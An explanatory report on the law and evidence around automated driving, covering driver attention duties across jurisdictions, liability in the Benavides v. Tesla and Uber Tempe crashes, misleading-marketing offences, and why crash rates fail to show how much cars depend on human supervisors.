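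In the United States, states make most of the rules about drivers, so the rules vary by state. Florida treats an automated driving system as the vehicle's operator while it is on, even if a person is at the wheel, and lifts its texting ban for that time. A vehicle that is not fully autonomous must alert a licensed person on board when the system fails, and must be able to reach a safe state if she does not take over. Florida does not require a regulator to approve the system first, so the person's duty depends on what the system can do rather than on an official decision. California requires manufacturers to get a permit before they put autonomous vehicles into public use.

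| Rule | Attention required | What should prompt the person to act |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, user-in-charge | Awake and receptive, with no duty to watch | A transition demand |
| UN Regulation 157 | Available to take over | A transition demand, with at least ten seconds to respond |
| UN Regulation 171 | Continuous supervision | Anything on the road that needs a response |
| Draft UN regulation on automated driving | Depends on the system's design | For systems that need a user, a demand with a period the manufacturer must justify |
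| Germany | Ready to perceive | A demand or obvious circumstances |
| France, partly automated cars | Ready to take over at once | A demand, a police or traffic officer, or an emergency vehicle |
| Florida, automated driving system on | No duty to watch | An alert that the system has failed |

None of these rules makes a driver's duty depend on how confident she is or how many years she has used the system without incident. They differ on who decides whether she may look away and how much she is still supposed to notice when she does.

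### Would a graded duty be better?

The sharp line between self-driving and supervised cars can seem wasteful. If one car is just safe enough to count as self-driving and another falls just short, the first car's user may watch a film while the second's must supervise continuously, even though the difference in risk is tiny. In the worked illustration of attention and failure rates, a car that fails once in 10 million miles costs everyone about $100 per 1,000 miles in harm and effort combined, whether its driver watches fully or not at all. If the driver could hold her attention at about a third of its maximum, the cost would fall to $52. A graded duty could therefore be valuable near the line, if people could perform it.

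The line also disadvantages the supervising driver. The Commissions protected the user-in-charge because they thought the law should not make unrealistic demands on people's ability to notice events. The owner of an excellent assistance system faces almost the same difficulty, since her car also drives for hours without needing her, but she gets no relief. The harder it becomes to keep watching, the closer her car probably is to the line, but the law makes no allowance for that difficulty until the car crosses it.

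A supervisor's duty shouldn't be lighter just because the task is hard. Her car still relies on somebody to catch its mistakes, and excusing her would leave nobody to do it. It would be better to make the task easier, for instance with a car that helps her stay alert, or to improve the system until it no longer needs her. A duty to watch "somewhat" would leave her the same failures to catch, and make it harder to judge afterwards whether she had met it.

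A more practical argument for Germany's intermediate duty is that a person who happens to notice a police car or thick smoke can sometimes help. British law also allows for that help, since the user-in-charge may take over when she sees a problem, but she commits no offence by failing to see it. Highways England, which ran England's main roads, warned the Commissions that someone who had been paying no attention might intervene unnecessarily and make things worse. It wanted cars to hand over control only after the person had clearly confirmed that she was taking it.

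British law would also limit what a user-in-charge may do when she doesn't have to watch the road. She could watch a film on the dashboard but not on her phone, and she could relax but not sleep. These rules are workable because a camera or a police officer can observe what she is doing, whereas nobody can see how much attention she is giving to the road. The rules could also vary with how much warning the car gives before she must take over. The law might allow films in a car that gives ten seconds' warning, and a nap in one that reliably gives several minutes' warning, as long as the car could wake her and stop safely if she slept on. She would not have to half-watch the road in either case.

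## Who is responsible when people trust the system more than it deserves?

A driver's confidence in her car does not change her legal duties on the road, but it can change who pays after a crash. Suppose the woman on the wet motorway is supervising her first car, the one with driver assistance, when it follows the old lane markings into the roadworks and injures a worker. She had looked down at a message because the car had steered through roadworks every week for two years. If the worker sues, a court may have to decide whether the driver was entitled to rely on the car and whether its manufacturer encouraged her to.

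### When is it reasonable to rely on a car?

To win a claim in negligence, the worker has to show that the driver took less care than a reasonable driver would have, and that he was hurt as a result. English courts apply the same standard to every driver. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the Court of Appeal held a learner to the standard of a competent, experienced driver, even though she was doing her best. Likewise, a driver who honestly believes that her car will avoid the cones is still negligent if a reasonable person would have kept watching.

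Her two years without trouble would probably not help her much, because they are weak evidence about rare failures and the manufacturer had told her to watch the road. She would almost certainly lose, and her motor insurance would pay the worker.

She would have a much better case in a car that the government had authorised as self-driving, since a court could hardly call her careless for looking away when the law allowed it. The question would then be how well the car drove. In their *Response to the Law Commissions' Consultation Paper Automated Vehicle*, Ramchurn, McAuley and colleagues at the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub, a British research programme, proposed holding the car itself to the *Nettleship* standard. Pedestrians could then expect the same safety from every vehicle, whether a person or a machine was driving.

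If the woman is also injured, she might claim against the manufacturer. Her carelessness would reduce her compensation under the rule of *contributory negligence*. The size of the reduction depends partly on how blameworthy she was for looking down, and a driver whom the manufacturer had encouraged to relax is less blameworthy than one who ignored a clear warning.

### What safety are people entitled to expect?

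A claim against the manufacturer would usually rest on *product liability*, which concerns the product's safety rather than anyone's carelessness. Under section 3 of Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987, a product is defective if its safety is not what "persons generally are entitled to expect". Courts consider how the manufacturer marketed the product, what warnings came with it, and how people could reasonably be expected to use it. Ramchurn and colleagues complain that, after three decades, this definition still leaves claimants, defendants and judges unsure what counts as a defect.

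Florida, where a jury has decided the best-known case on driver assistance, has a similar *consumer-expectations test*. A product fails it if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a way the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. Florida courts also use a *risk-utility test*, which a product fails if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger and the product was not reasonably safe without that design. Because both tests cover foreseeable dangers, a manufacturer cannot escape liability just by pointing out that drivers shouldn't text.

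Advertising can affect both the manufacturer's responsibility and the driver's. Two companies might sell identical assistance systems, but one shows a driver watching the road in its adverts, while the other shows a driver with her hands in her lap. The cars are equally likely to hit a parked lorry, but the second company's customers have more reason to think their car will stop. If it doesn't, they have a stronger argument that the car is defective and a better excuse for having looked away.

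Warnings can reduce the manufacturer's responsibility. If a warning in the manual always protected the manufacturer, it could promise a great deal in its advertisements and retract those promises in the manual. But a company would gain nothing by describing its system honestly if warnings never counted.

### The dropped phone in Key Largo

The Florida case, *Benavides v. Tesla*, arose from a crash on 25 April 2019. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes George McGee driving his Tesla Model S on a rural road a few miles from home. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, was steering and limited the car to 45 miles an hour on that kind of road. McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62, then dropped his phone and reached down for it.

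The road ended at a junction with a stop sign. McGee later accepted that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which at his speed would have given him about 11 seconds. The car ran the stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt. The Tesla had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it neither braked nor sounded an alarm. About a minute earlier, it had displayed a message that cruise control would not brake while McGee was overriding it.

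McGee knew that the car was not self-driving and that he had to watch for stop signs, but he believed it would stop for a parked car. He thought of Autopilot as a "copilot", and Judge Beth Bloom wrote that a juror might see him as a captain who took final responsibility for the voyage but thought his first mate could handle the ship. A supervising driver can therefore understand his duty and still trust the car too much.

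Tesla also had some evidence of how McGee behaved. In three months, his car had recorded 23 "strikeouts", a penalty for inattention. He often cleared a strikeout by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and turning Autopilot on again. On the trip that ended in the crash, he had already received one strikeout, and one more chime would have triggered another.

### What the advertising changed

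Before the trial, Tesla argued that it had no duty to warn McGee because everyone knows that driving without looking is dangerous. Bloom thought the question was instead whether it was obvious that drivers could not rely on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and she concluded that reasonable people could disagree about that.

One reason was what Tesla had told the public. A Tesla commercial had claimed that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", and Elon Musk, its chief executive, had said that cars on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers. There was no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial, and he did not think Musk's statements had affected his decision to buy the car. This made no difference to whether the danger was obvious, because that test concerns a reasonable person rather than the particular driver. McGee's own knowledge mattered separately,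 because a manufacturer need not warn someone of a danger he already understands.

In a remark in the court record, Musk came close to arguing that drivers need to pay less attention as a system earns trust. He said that monitoring the driver makes sense if a system is no more reliable than a human, but does not help much if it is "dramatically better". He expected Autopilot to need hands-on-wheel checks for at least another six months. The general claim is defensible, but an owner who heard it in 2019 might have relaxed because of a forecast about a later system.

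Messages on the car's screen told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel but did not mention injury or death, so Bloom treated them as instructions rather than warnings. The owner's manual did mention death, and its wording appeared clear, but McGee had never read it. In Florida, that normally defeats a claim that the warning was inadequate. Bloom let this claim go to the jury because an expert had testified that the electronic manual was difficult to use, so Tesla might have been partly to blame for McGee not reading it.

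Her order did not establish that the advertising had misled anyone, because at that stage a judge must read the evidence in the plaintiffs' favour and decide only whether a jury could agree with them. Some of the evidence was weak. The plaintiffs' expert Mary Cummings admitted that she had no study showing that the name "Autopilot" confused drivers. In a German survey commissioned by Tesla, 47 of 675 drivers (about 7%) thought the car could drive itself. Bloom also dismissed a claim of negligent misrepresentation (Fortune, 2025), so jurors heard about Tesla's statements mainly as evidence of what people would expect from the car.

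### How the jury divided the loss

In August 2025, jurors found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Reuters (2025) reported that the jurors valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million and added $200 million in *punitive damages*, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate anyone. Tesla (2025) said in a motion after the trial that Angulo's share of the losses was $70 million, which leaves $59 million for the Benavides estate.

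| Award | Total | McGee's share | Tesla's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides estate | $59 million | $39.5 million | $19.5 million |
| Dillon Angulo | $70 million | $46.9 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | None | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | $86.4 million | $242.6 million |

McGee was not a defendant in this trial and will not pay the share shown in the table. The plaintiffs had sued him separately and settled. He may therefore pay much less than Tesla, even though jurors considered him twice as responsible.

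Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) called the verdict a warning that blaming the driver may not work with juries. It may have helped the plaintiffs that the victims were third parties, which was a first for such a case according to the school's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. A driver who sues after trusting his own car has to explain why he looked away, but Benavides and Angulo had made no decision about Autopilot.

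Tesla maintains that McGee alone caused the crash. He was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, and Tesla says no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash. It adds that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many others, so verdicts like this one will discourage manufacturers from offering such features. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, argues that ordinary buyers in 2019 would not have expected a car to take back control from a driver who was overriding it. It also warns that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane might brake for harmless ones and be hit from behind.

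These are good arguments against requiring the car to stop for the Tahoe. They are less convincing against the plaintiffs' other complaints, that Tesla let McGee use Autopilot on a road it was not designed for and did too little to make him pay attention. The manual advised against using Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, on such roads, but the car let him switch it on anyway. After 23 strikeouts, his inattention was foreseeable. Still, the plaintiffs' own experts conceded that he might have dropped his phone and looked for it in any car.

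In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Claims Journal's article of the same title (2026) gives the same compensation figures for Tesla as the table above. Tesla has since asked a federal appeals court to throw the verdict out (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). The plaintiffs replied that McGee was misled and that jurors had heard enough to conclude that Autopilot's marketing and defects led to the crash (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026).

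The appeal is pending, and the amount could fall even if Tesla loses the argument over fault. Tesla argues that Florida law limits punitive damages to three times the compensation it owes, which would reduce them from $200 million to about $128 million. It also argues that it should owe no punitive damages, because a Florida appeals court rejected them in a similar case in 2025.

### When nobody can tell who caused the crash

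Dividing fault requires some idea of what the driver and the car each contributed. Ramchurn and colleagues warned that working this out could be an "insurmountable challenge" when a person and an automated system share the driving. They were concerned about *causal uncertainty*, where an injured person can show that something went wrong but cannot prove which of several possible causes was responsible. A claimant might have a good case against the driver and manufacturer together but be unable to prove one against the manufacturer alone.

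The Tesla case had this problem even though the car had recorded a lot of data. Both sides agreed that Autopilot was still on in some form when McGee pressed the accelerator, but disagreed about whether pressing it had disabled emergency braking. Cummings could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the brakes or the braking system had failed on its own. The claim survived because Florida law allows an injury to have several causes and requires only that the defect be a substantial one. The plaintiffs did not have to prove that the crash would have been impossible in another car.

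British claimants who sue a manufacturer also have to prove that the defect caused their injury. The worker in the roadworks can avoid this by suing the driver, because it is much easier to show that she was reading a message than to find a fault in her car's software. Her insurer pays him either way. If the insurer then tries to recover some of the money from the manufacturer, it faces the same problem of proof. If it gives up, the official explanation of the crash is likely to be that she wasn't looking.

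### The British scheme: the insurer pays first

Parliament dealt with part of this problem for self-driving cars in the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. Under section 2, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the people injured, who do not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the car was defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

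Under this scheme, an injured cyclist has to show only that the car caused the accident and was driving itself at the time. It may still be unclear why the car crashed, but the insurer has to deal with that uncertainty. An insurer can afford software experts and may see enough similar crashes to recognise a pattern.

Section 3, *Contributory negligence etc*, lets the insurer pay an injured person less if she partly caused the accident or her injuries. Suppose the woman is using a self-driving feature and suffers injuries worth £100,000 that wearing her seat belt would have prevented. Courts usually take off a quarter in such cases, so she would receive £75,000. The insurer could hardly reduce her compensation for watching a film, because the law allowed her to do that. It could reduce it for ignoring a transition demand, if that contributed to the crash.

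Under the same section, the person in charge gets nothing from the insurer if the accident was "wholly due" to her negligence in letting the car begin to drive itself when that was not appropriate. She might lose her whole claim, for example, if she switched on a motorway feature in thick snow against the manufacturer's clear instructions. A cyclist hit by the car would still receive compensation, because the rule applies only to the person in charge.

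The exclusion is narrow because it covers only accidents wholly due to her decision to let the car start driving itself. If a sensor fault also contributed, the exclusion does not apply, although the insurer could still argue for a reduction. A user who switches the feature on in sunshine and leaves it on as snow starts to fall has not obviously broken this rule, even if she now trusts the car more than she should. That seems right, because the car is supposed to detect the snow.

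The 2018 Act doesn't help someone who relies too much on driver assistance, because it covers only vehicles that the government has recognised as self-driving. The ordinary rules of negligence and product liability still govern accidents with assistance systems. Insurers would therefore treat the same injury quite differently in the two kinds of car.

### The safety operator in Tempe

Criminal courts cannot divide a sentence between a person and a company the way a civil jury can divide damages. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, Uber's safety operator, was alone at the wheel, and her job was to watch the road and take over if the automated system made a mistake.

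The National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, reported on the crash in 2019. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road outside a pedestrian crossing. The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact but waited another second before responding, a delay engineers had included to prevent false alarms. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving.

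Vasquez had been streaming a television programme on her phone, and investigators found that she had looked away from the road for about a third of the trip. She looked up about a second before the impact. The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down, and it named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

The board also listed Uber's failings as contributing causes. The company had not properly assessed the risks of testing, had supervised its operators poorly, and had no adequate way to deal with their complacency. Test cars had carried two people until Uber removed the second the previous autumn. A camera filmed the remaining operator, but managers rarely checked the recordings. The board criticised Arizona's lack of oversight as well, and noted that Herzberg was impaired and had crossed outside a crosswalk.

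In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The following year a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation. Uber had settled privately with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash, but only Vasquez got a criminal record.

### Does blame fall on the nearest human?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that buckles in a collision to protect the people inside. When the system fails, the operator takes the blame, even if she had little control over what it did, and this protects the system's reputation and its makers. Elish finds this pattern in accounts of the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which focused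 on operators and pilots who were struggling to understand their instruments.

Blame may fall on the operator partly because the operator's mistake is easy to describe. Jurors can watch a video of Vasquez looking down, but Uber's failings were spread across decisions about staffing, software and supervision, each of which may have seemed reasonable to the person who made it. Uncertainty about causation in civil claims also tends to shift blame to the human, who is often the easiest defendant to prove a case against.

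The obvious reply is that Vasquez and McGee both knew they had to pay attention and chose not to. Vasquez streamed a programme when her job was to watch the road, and McGee had received dozens of warnings. An employee who decides to look away is still responsible for that decision, even if the company supervised her poorly.

This is a fair reply about these two people, but it does not apply to everyone who fails to intervene. Some drivers on the Volvo test track were watching the road and still crashed, and vigilance can fade on a long drive even when people try to maintain it. These drivers did not make a choice like streaming a programme, and a court that treated them as if they had would be punishing them for an ordinary human limitation.

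A company can still be responsible when the operator is guilty. Uber gave one person a task that people are known to do badly, removed her colleague, and seldom checked on her. Those decisions would have been dangerous even if she had never picked up her phone, because a different operator might have stopped concentrating. Elish's argument is strongest as a reason to keep investigating after finding a careless human. The safety board kept investigating in Tempe, and the Florida jury also looked beyond the driver when it assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility. British law protects a user-in-charge from much of the blame by giving her immunity from most driving offences, but a supervising driver has no such immunity.

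### Stopping misplaced confidence before a crash

Lawsuits deal with misplaced trust only after somebody has been hurt. Sections 78 and 79 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* are meant to prevent some of that trust by making misleading marketing a crime. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission recommended these offences after concluding that existing law gave drivers too little protection.

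Section 78 lets ministers reserve certain words or symbols for vehicles with official self-driving status. In its 2025 consultation, *Automated vehicles: protecting marketing terms*, the government asked which terms to include. If "self-driving" is reserved, a company that offers owners a trial of unauthorised "self-driving software" will commit an offence, even if the small print tells them to watch the road. A firm advertising a "self-drive van for hire" would not normally commit an offence, because nobody would think the van drives itself.

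Section 79 covers marketing likely to confuse people into thinking that an unauthorised vehicle can travel autonomously, whatever words it uses. An advertisement showing such a car with nobody at the wheel could break the law even without a caption, and so could an insurance advertisement using the same footage. The maximum penalty for either offence is two years in prison and an unlimited fine. Directors and managers can be personally liable if they agreed to the offence or allowed it through neglect.

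These offences avoid the main difficulties of the Florida case, because a prosecutor does not have to prove that a particular driver saw the advertisement, believed it and looked away because of it. Prosecutors can also act before any crash, which makes sense because drivers learn about their cars largely from advertising, branding and the media. The consultation quotes a driving instructor who said that drivers "rarely engage fully with the manufacturer's instructions", as was true of McGee.

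China's government has also acted on marketing. In March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 using an assistance feature called Navigation on Autopilot was in a crash that killed three students. The following month, the industry ministry told manufacturers not to advertise driver assistance with terms such as "autonomous driving". Xiaomi renamed its Pilot Pro system Assisted Driving Pro. A more modest name should help new buyers, but existing owners may not have started to watch the road more closely.

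The British offences are deliberately limited to businesses promoting a product to people who might use the vehicle, so they do not cover academic discussion or what a developer tells its investors. A company that ran Tesla's "legal reasons" commercial for an unauthorised car in Britain today would be an obvious candidate for prosecution under section 79. The offences would not cover a chief executive's prediction to investors, even if car owners heard it on the news and believed it.

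They also exempt vehicles that the government has authorised. If a manufacturer told owners of an authorised car that they could safely sleep at the wheel, when they had to stay awake for a transition demand, it would have to be held responsible under other laws. Marketing rules also can't address the trust that drivers develop by using a car. The woman who looked down in the roadworks may have ignored the advertisements and trusted her car because it had always worked.

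## Why is dependency hard to assess when only some vehicles need a user-in-charge?

The car and the woman who looked down in the roadworks depended on each other. A researcher could measure her dependence on the car by switching off the assistance and watching her drive. Measuring the car's dependence on her would mean removing her and counting the crashes. Nobody can responsibly do that on a public road, so researchers have to rely on records of ordinary driving. Those records would be much easier to interpret if every automated vehicle required the same thing of the person inside.

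### Where the roles mix

A single car can have several automated features that require different things of a driver. If an insurer recorded only that the automation was on for 35 of her 40 miles, it would combine miles when she had to supervise the automation with miles when she could lawfully read her messages.

Suppose a driver supervises the assistance in her own car on weekdays, acts as the user-in-charge of her husband's car at weekends, and takes a driverless taxi home from the station. Her own car's log might show that she steers by hand for ten miles a week, but it would not include the taxi rides that replaced trips she used to drive, so she could be more out of practice than the log suggests. A hire company can log everything its car did with 100 customers but may know nothing about the cars they usually drive.

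Other drivers can also make up for a car's mistakes. If a driverless taxi pulls out too early and a van driver brakes hard to avoid it, there is no crash to record. The taxi needs no user-in-charge, but its safety at that moment depended on the van driver.

Loose labels make it harder to separate vehicles that need a supervisor from those that don't. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (Dong, Cappuccio and colleagues, 2023) points out that most systems advertised as "autonomous" are Level 2 or Level 3. A count of crashes involving "autonomous vehicles" could therefore include cars that needed constant supervision.

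### Equal crash rates, unequal dependency

Suppose a failure is a mistake that will cause a crash unless a person corrects it. Then

crashes = failures × (1 − share caught by the human)

A supervised car that fails ten times per million miles, with a driver who catches 99% of the failures, crashes 0.1 times per million miles. A driverless car that fails 0.1 times per million miles has the same crash rate. If the driver stopped supervising, the supervised car's crash rate would rise a hundredfold, to ten per million miles, while the driverless car's rate would stay the same because it doesn't rely on a supervisor.

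Suppose that supervised cars and driverless cars each cover 100 million miles and have ten crashes. A report that pools them will show 20 crashes in 200 million miles, a total that could also come from two supervised fleets or two driverless ones. But drivers in the supervised cars prevented another 990 crashes. Those 990 events show how much the cars depended on people, and a crash database would contain none of them.

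The crash rate alone is compatible with almost any degree of dependency:

| Failures per million miles | Share caught by a person | Crashes per million miles | Crashes per million miles with nobody watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | None | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.1 | 1 |
| 10 | 99% | 0.1 | 10 |
| 100 | 99.9% | 0.1 | 100 |

Trends in the crash rate can mislead in the same way. If an update halves the supervised car's failures to five per million miles and its drivers relax until they catch only 98%, the crash rate stays at 0.1 per million miles. Drivers in the earlier monitoring model behave like this, relaxing just enough to cancel each improvement. If drivers relax by the same amount without the update, the crash rate doubles to 0.2, and an analyst who sees only that rate may blame the software.

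### Why counting interventions isn't enough

Counting how often drivers take over can exaggerate how much a car depends on them, because they take over for many reasons, including impatience and nerves. Suppose a driver takes over 200 times in a million miles, and only ten of those times would otherwise have ended in a crash. Counting all 200 as prevented crashes would overstate the car's dependency on her by a factor of 20.

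Some interventions also cause crashes. Suppose a car would crash 0.1 times per million miles on its own. A driver who prevents half of those crashes but causes another 0.1 per million miles by swerving unnecessarily raises the total to 0.15.

Drivers also prevent some failures in ways that the car's record doesn't show. A driver who distrusts her car in roadworks may switch the assistance off a mile before the cones. The assistance can't fail while it is off, so the car's record looks better than it would if she had left it on.

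Comparisons between types of car also have to allow for where they drive. Suppose supervised cars have 0.1 crashes per million miles on motorways and 1 in cities, while driverless cars crash 20% less often on both, at 0.08 and 0.8. If the supervised cars do 90% of their miles on motorways and the driverless cars do 90% of theirs in cities, the overall rates are 0.19 for supervised cars and 0.73 for driverless cars. The driverless cars look almost four times as dangerous, though they are safer on both kinds of road.

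Removing the person from the car may only move the dependency elsewhere. Dong and colleagues doubt that robotaxis are mature, partly because the vehicles still need safety drivers or remote drivers. Remote staff can also advise a car without driving it. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo taxis stopped at dark traffic lights. Waymo later said that its cars could handle such junctions but sometimes sent staff requests to confirm what to do, and that a surge of these requests had caused delays. Crash figures are a poor measure of this kind of dependency because a taxi that stopped may not have crashed.

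Software updates change the car during a study. If a fleet drives one million miles on a version that fails ten times per million miles, then nine million on a version that fails once per million, its average is 1.9 failures per million miles, which matches neither version's rate. Updates can also change where people use the system. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for European regulators about its assistance system, FSD (Supervised), reports that motorways' share of the system's North American mileage fell from 68% in 2024 to 63% in 2025. Tesla attributes the shift to a major software release at the end of 2024. Total mileage grew about 4.5 times over the same period, so the people using the system probably changed too.

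### What Waymo's driverless record can show

The main difficulty does not affect Waymo's figures because they cover only trips without a human driver, so nobody in the driving seat could have lowered the crash rate by intervening. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271.3 million such miles up to June 2026. That is 82% lower than its benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas.

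This is good evidence that the service can operate safely without an on-board supervisor in the places it serves. It doesn't measure how often remote staff helped or how often other road users got out of the way. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, to match how police records count vehicles. If the van driver swerved to avoid the taxi and hit a lamp post, this comparison would not count the crash against Waymo.

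Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes motorways, and although it adjusts for the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive, it cannot fully adjust for the time of day. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers. This is reasonable for judging the technology's effect on safety today, as Waymo argues, but a car that beats this average might still be worse than a sober, attentive driver.

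Independent researchers have reached a similar conclusion. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. The study used about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024.

Supervised and driverless trips also need separate figures. Of Waymo's 89 police-reportable crashes, 64 happened in driverless operation and 25 under supervision. Dividing the 64 driverless crashes by the driverless mileage gives about 1.3 crashes per million miles. Wrongly including the 25 supervised crashes would raise that rate to about 1.8.

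The 25 supervised crashes could help show what the safety drivers contributed, but only if the supervised mileage is known. If the crashes occurred over 10 million miles, the rate would be 2.5 per million, nearly twice the driverless rate, whereas over 40 million miles it would be about 0.6, or half the driverless rate. Even with the correct mileage, the comparison would be inconclusive, because a company may use safety drivers mainly in new areas or with untested software.

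### What Tesla's supervised record can show

Tesla's figures measure the car and its driver together. In *Article 39*, Tesla reports that cars using FSD (Supervised) had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions than manually driven Teslas with modern safety features, depending on the type of road. It credits these results partly to the driver's ability to take over, and argues against judging the system on its manoeuvres alone.

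That is fair for a product that always has a supervisor, but by the same argument, the figures are poor evidence of what would happen without one. Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site, quotes Tesla's headline claim of one major collision every 5.3 million miles under supervision, compared with one every 660,000 miles for the average US driver. If drivers had prevented 90% of the major collisions the system would otherwise have had, it would have one every 530,000 miles on its own, and if they had prevented 99%, one every 53,000 miles. If they had prevented more than about 88%, the unsupervised car would do worse than Tesla's own figure for the average driver.

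The headline comparison is also open to doubt. Tesla had no directly comparable federal figures for motorways and other roads, so it estimated the national split from its own manually driven cars. Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated-vehicle safety, argues in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that the company's methods, read carefully, do not support its main safety claims.

The comparison with manually driven Teslas is stronger because it uses one manufacturer's cars and separates types of road. But Tesla acknowledges that the comparison does not control for weather, traffic, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. Drivers may switch the system off when conditions get worse, in which case the harder miles would be counted as manual driving.

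More supervised driving will not fill the main gap in the evidence, which is how many collisions the drivers prevented. EVwire, a trade newsletter, reports that Tesla collected data from about 70,000 European users between April and August 2026. Such data can make the combined crash rate more precise, but that rate includes only the collisions that happened.

Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes involving Tesla's robotaxis in an estimated 800,000 miles in Austin, or one every 57,000 miles. This total cannot show how many crashes safety monitors prevented, because Tesla launched the service with monitors in the cars and began offering some rides without them in January 2026. The rate also can't safely be compared with Tesla's figure of one minor collision every 229,000 miles for the average driver, because robotaxi companies have had to report minor impacts that most drivers would not.

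### What American crash reports leave out

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, requires companies to report certain crashes involving automation. According to IIHS, companies do not have to report their mileage or whether a human driver was involved in those miles. Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage but other companies do not, so the researchers could not calculate crash rates for its competitors.

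To count crashes, the researchers first had to remove hundreds of duplicates and incidents that did not qualify, such as those with the automation off. They judged that people would probably have reported only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes to the police.

Companies and regulators can also disagree about which crashes involved the automation. In a letter to NHTSA criticising Tesla's safety claims, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote that Tesla counts a crash against its system only if the system was on within the previous five seconds, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). Suppose a driver grabs the wheel to correct her car, which turns the system off, then loses control and hits a barrier eight seconds later. Under the five-second rule, this counts as a manual crash, which makes the system look safer and manual driving look more dangerous.

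The longer window has the opposite weakness, because it can include crashes that the system didn't cause. A driver could switch the assistance off at a junction, drive normally for 25 seconds and then carelessly hit a cyclist. A regulator looking for defects has good reason to collect such cases, but somebody still has to work out what the system contributed.

The senators want companies to report mileage, road type and incidents other than crashes. They also note that NHTSA describes its scheme as an early warning of defects and says it was not designed for comparing companies. That is a legitimate purpose, and crash counts can reveal a dangerous pattern even without mileage, but they cannot show how much a car's safety depends on its driver.

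### What Britain's annual assessment would need

Britain has a chance to collect better records from the start. Under section 38 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, ministers must monitor authorised self-driving vehicles and publish an assessment every year. In its June 2026 consultation, the Department for Transport said this will cover two aims: that the vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that they make Britain's roads safer than they would otherwise be.

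The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* already lets ministers require both the companies responsible for authorised vehicles and the operators of journeys without a user-in-charge to collect and share information. How useful these powers are depends on which information ministers request.

| Record | What it would help to distinguish |
|---|---|
| Feature engaged and software version | A car that needed a user-in-charge from one that did not |
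| Transition demands and responses | A user who took over from one who left the car to stop itself |
| Interventions, including remote help | A car that coped alone from one that somebody helped |
| Person's attention before and during the event | A user who was ready from one who was lucky |
| Simulation of what would have happened without help | A necessary rescue from a needless intervention |

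Each record is much less useful without the others. Suppose the woman is the user-in-charge on the wet motorway and takes the wheel three seconds before the car reaches the cones. The log shows that the self-driving feature was on and had not issued a demand, and the cabin camera shows that she had just looked up from her film. Engineers can simulate the next few seconds as if she had done nothing. If the simulated car hits the cones, she rescued a car that was supposed to be safe without her watching. If it changes lane a second later, her intervention was unnecessary.

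Waymo published an analysis of this kind in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020), which covered 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, nearly all with a trained operator at the wheel. It reported 18 actual collisions or minor contacts, and another 29 that occurred only in simulations of what would have happened if the operator had not taken over. By this count, the operators prevented about 62% of the 47 contacts.

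The company ran these simulations itself and had to assume how other road users would have reacted. Those assumptions become less reliable the longer a simulation runs. Trained operators are also likely to catch more failures than commuters would. Still, the analysis gives an estimate of dependency, which a crash rate could not provide.

Some of the 80 respondents to an earlier Department for Transport call for evidence suggested similar records, with separate mileage for vehicles with no user-in-charge, vehicles with a safety driver and vehicles driven by people. Others asked for data on disengagements, remote drivers and software changes. Some companies objected to reporting near misses because they considered it neither useful nor practical for judging an automated system.

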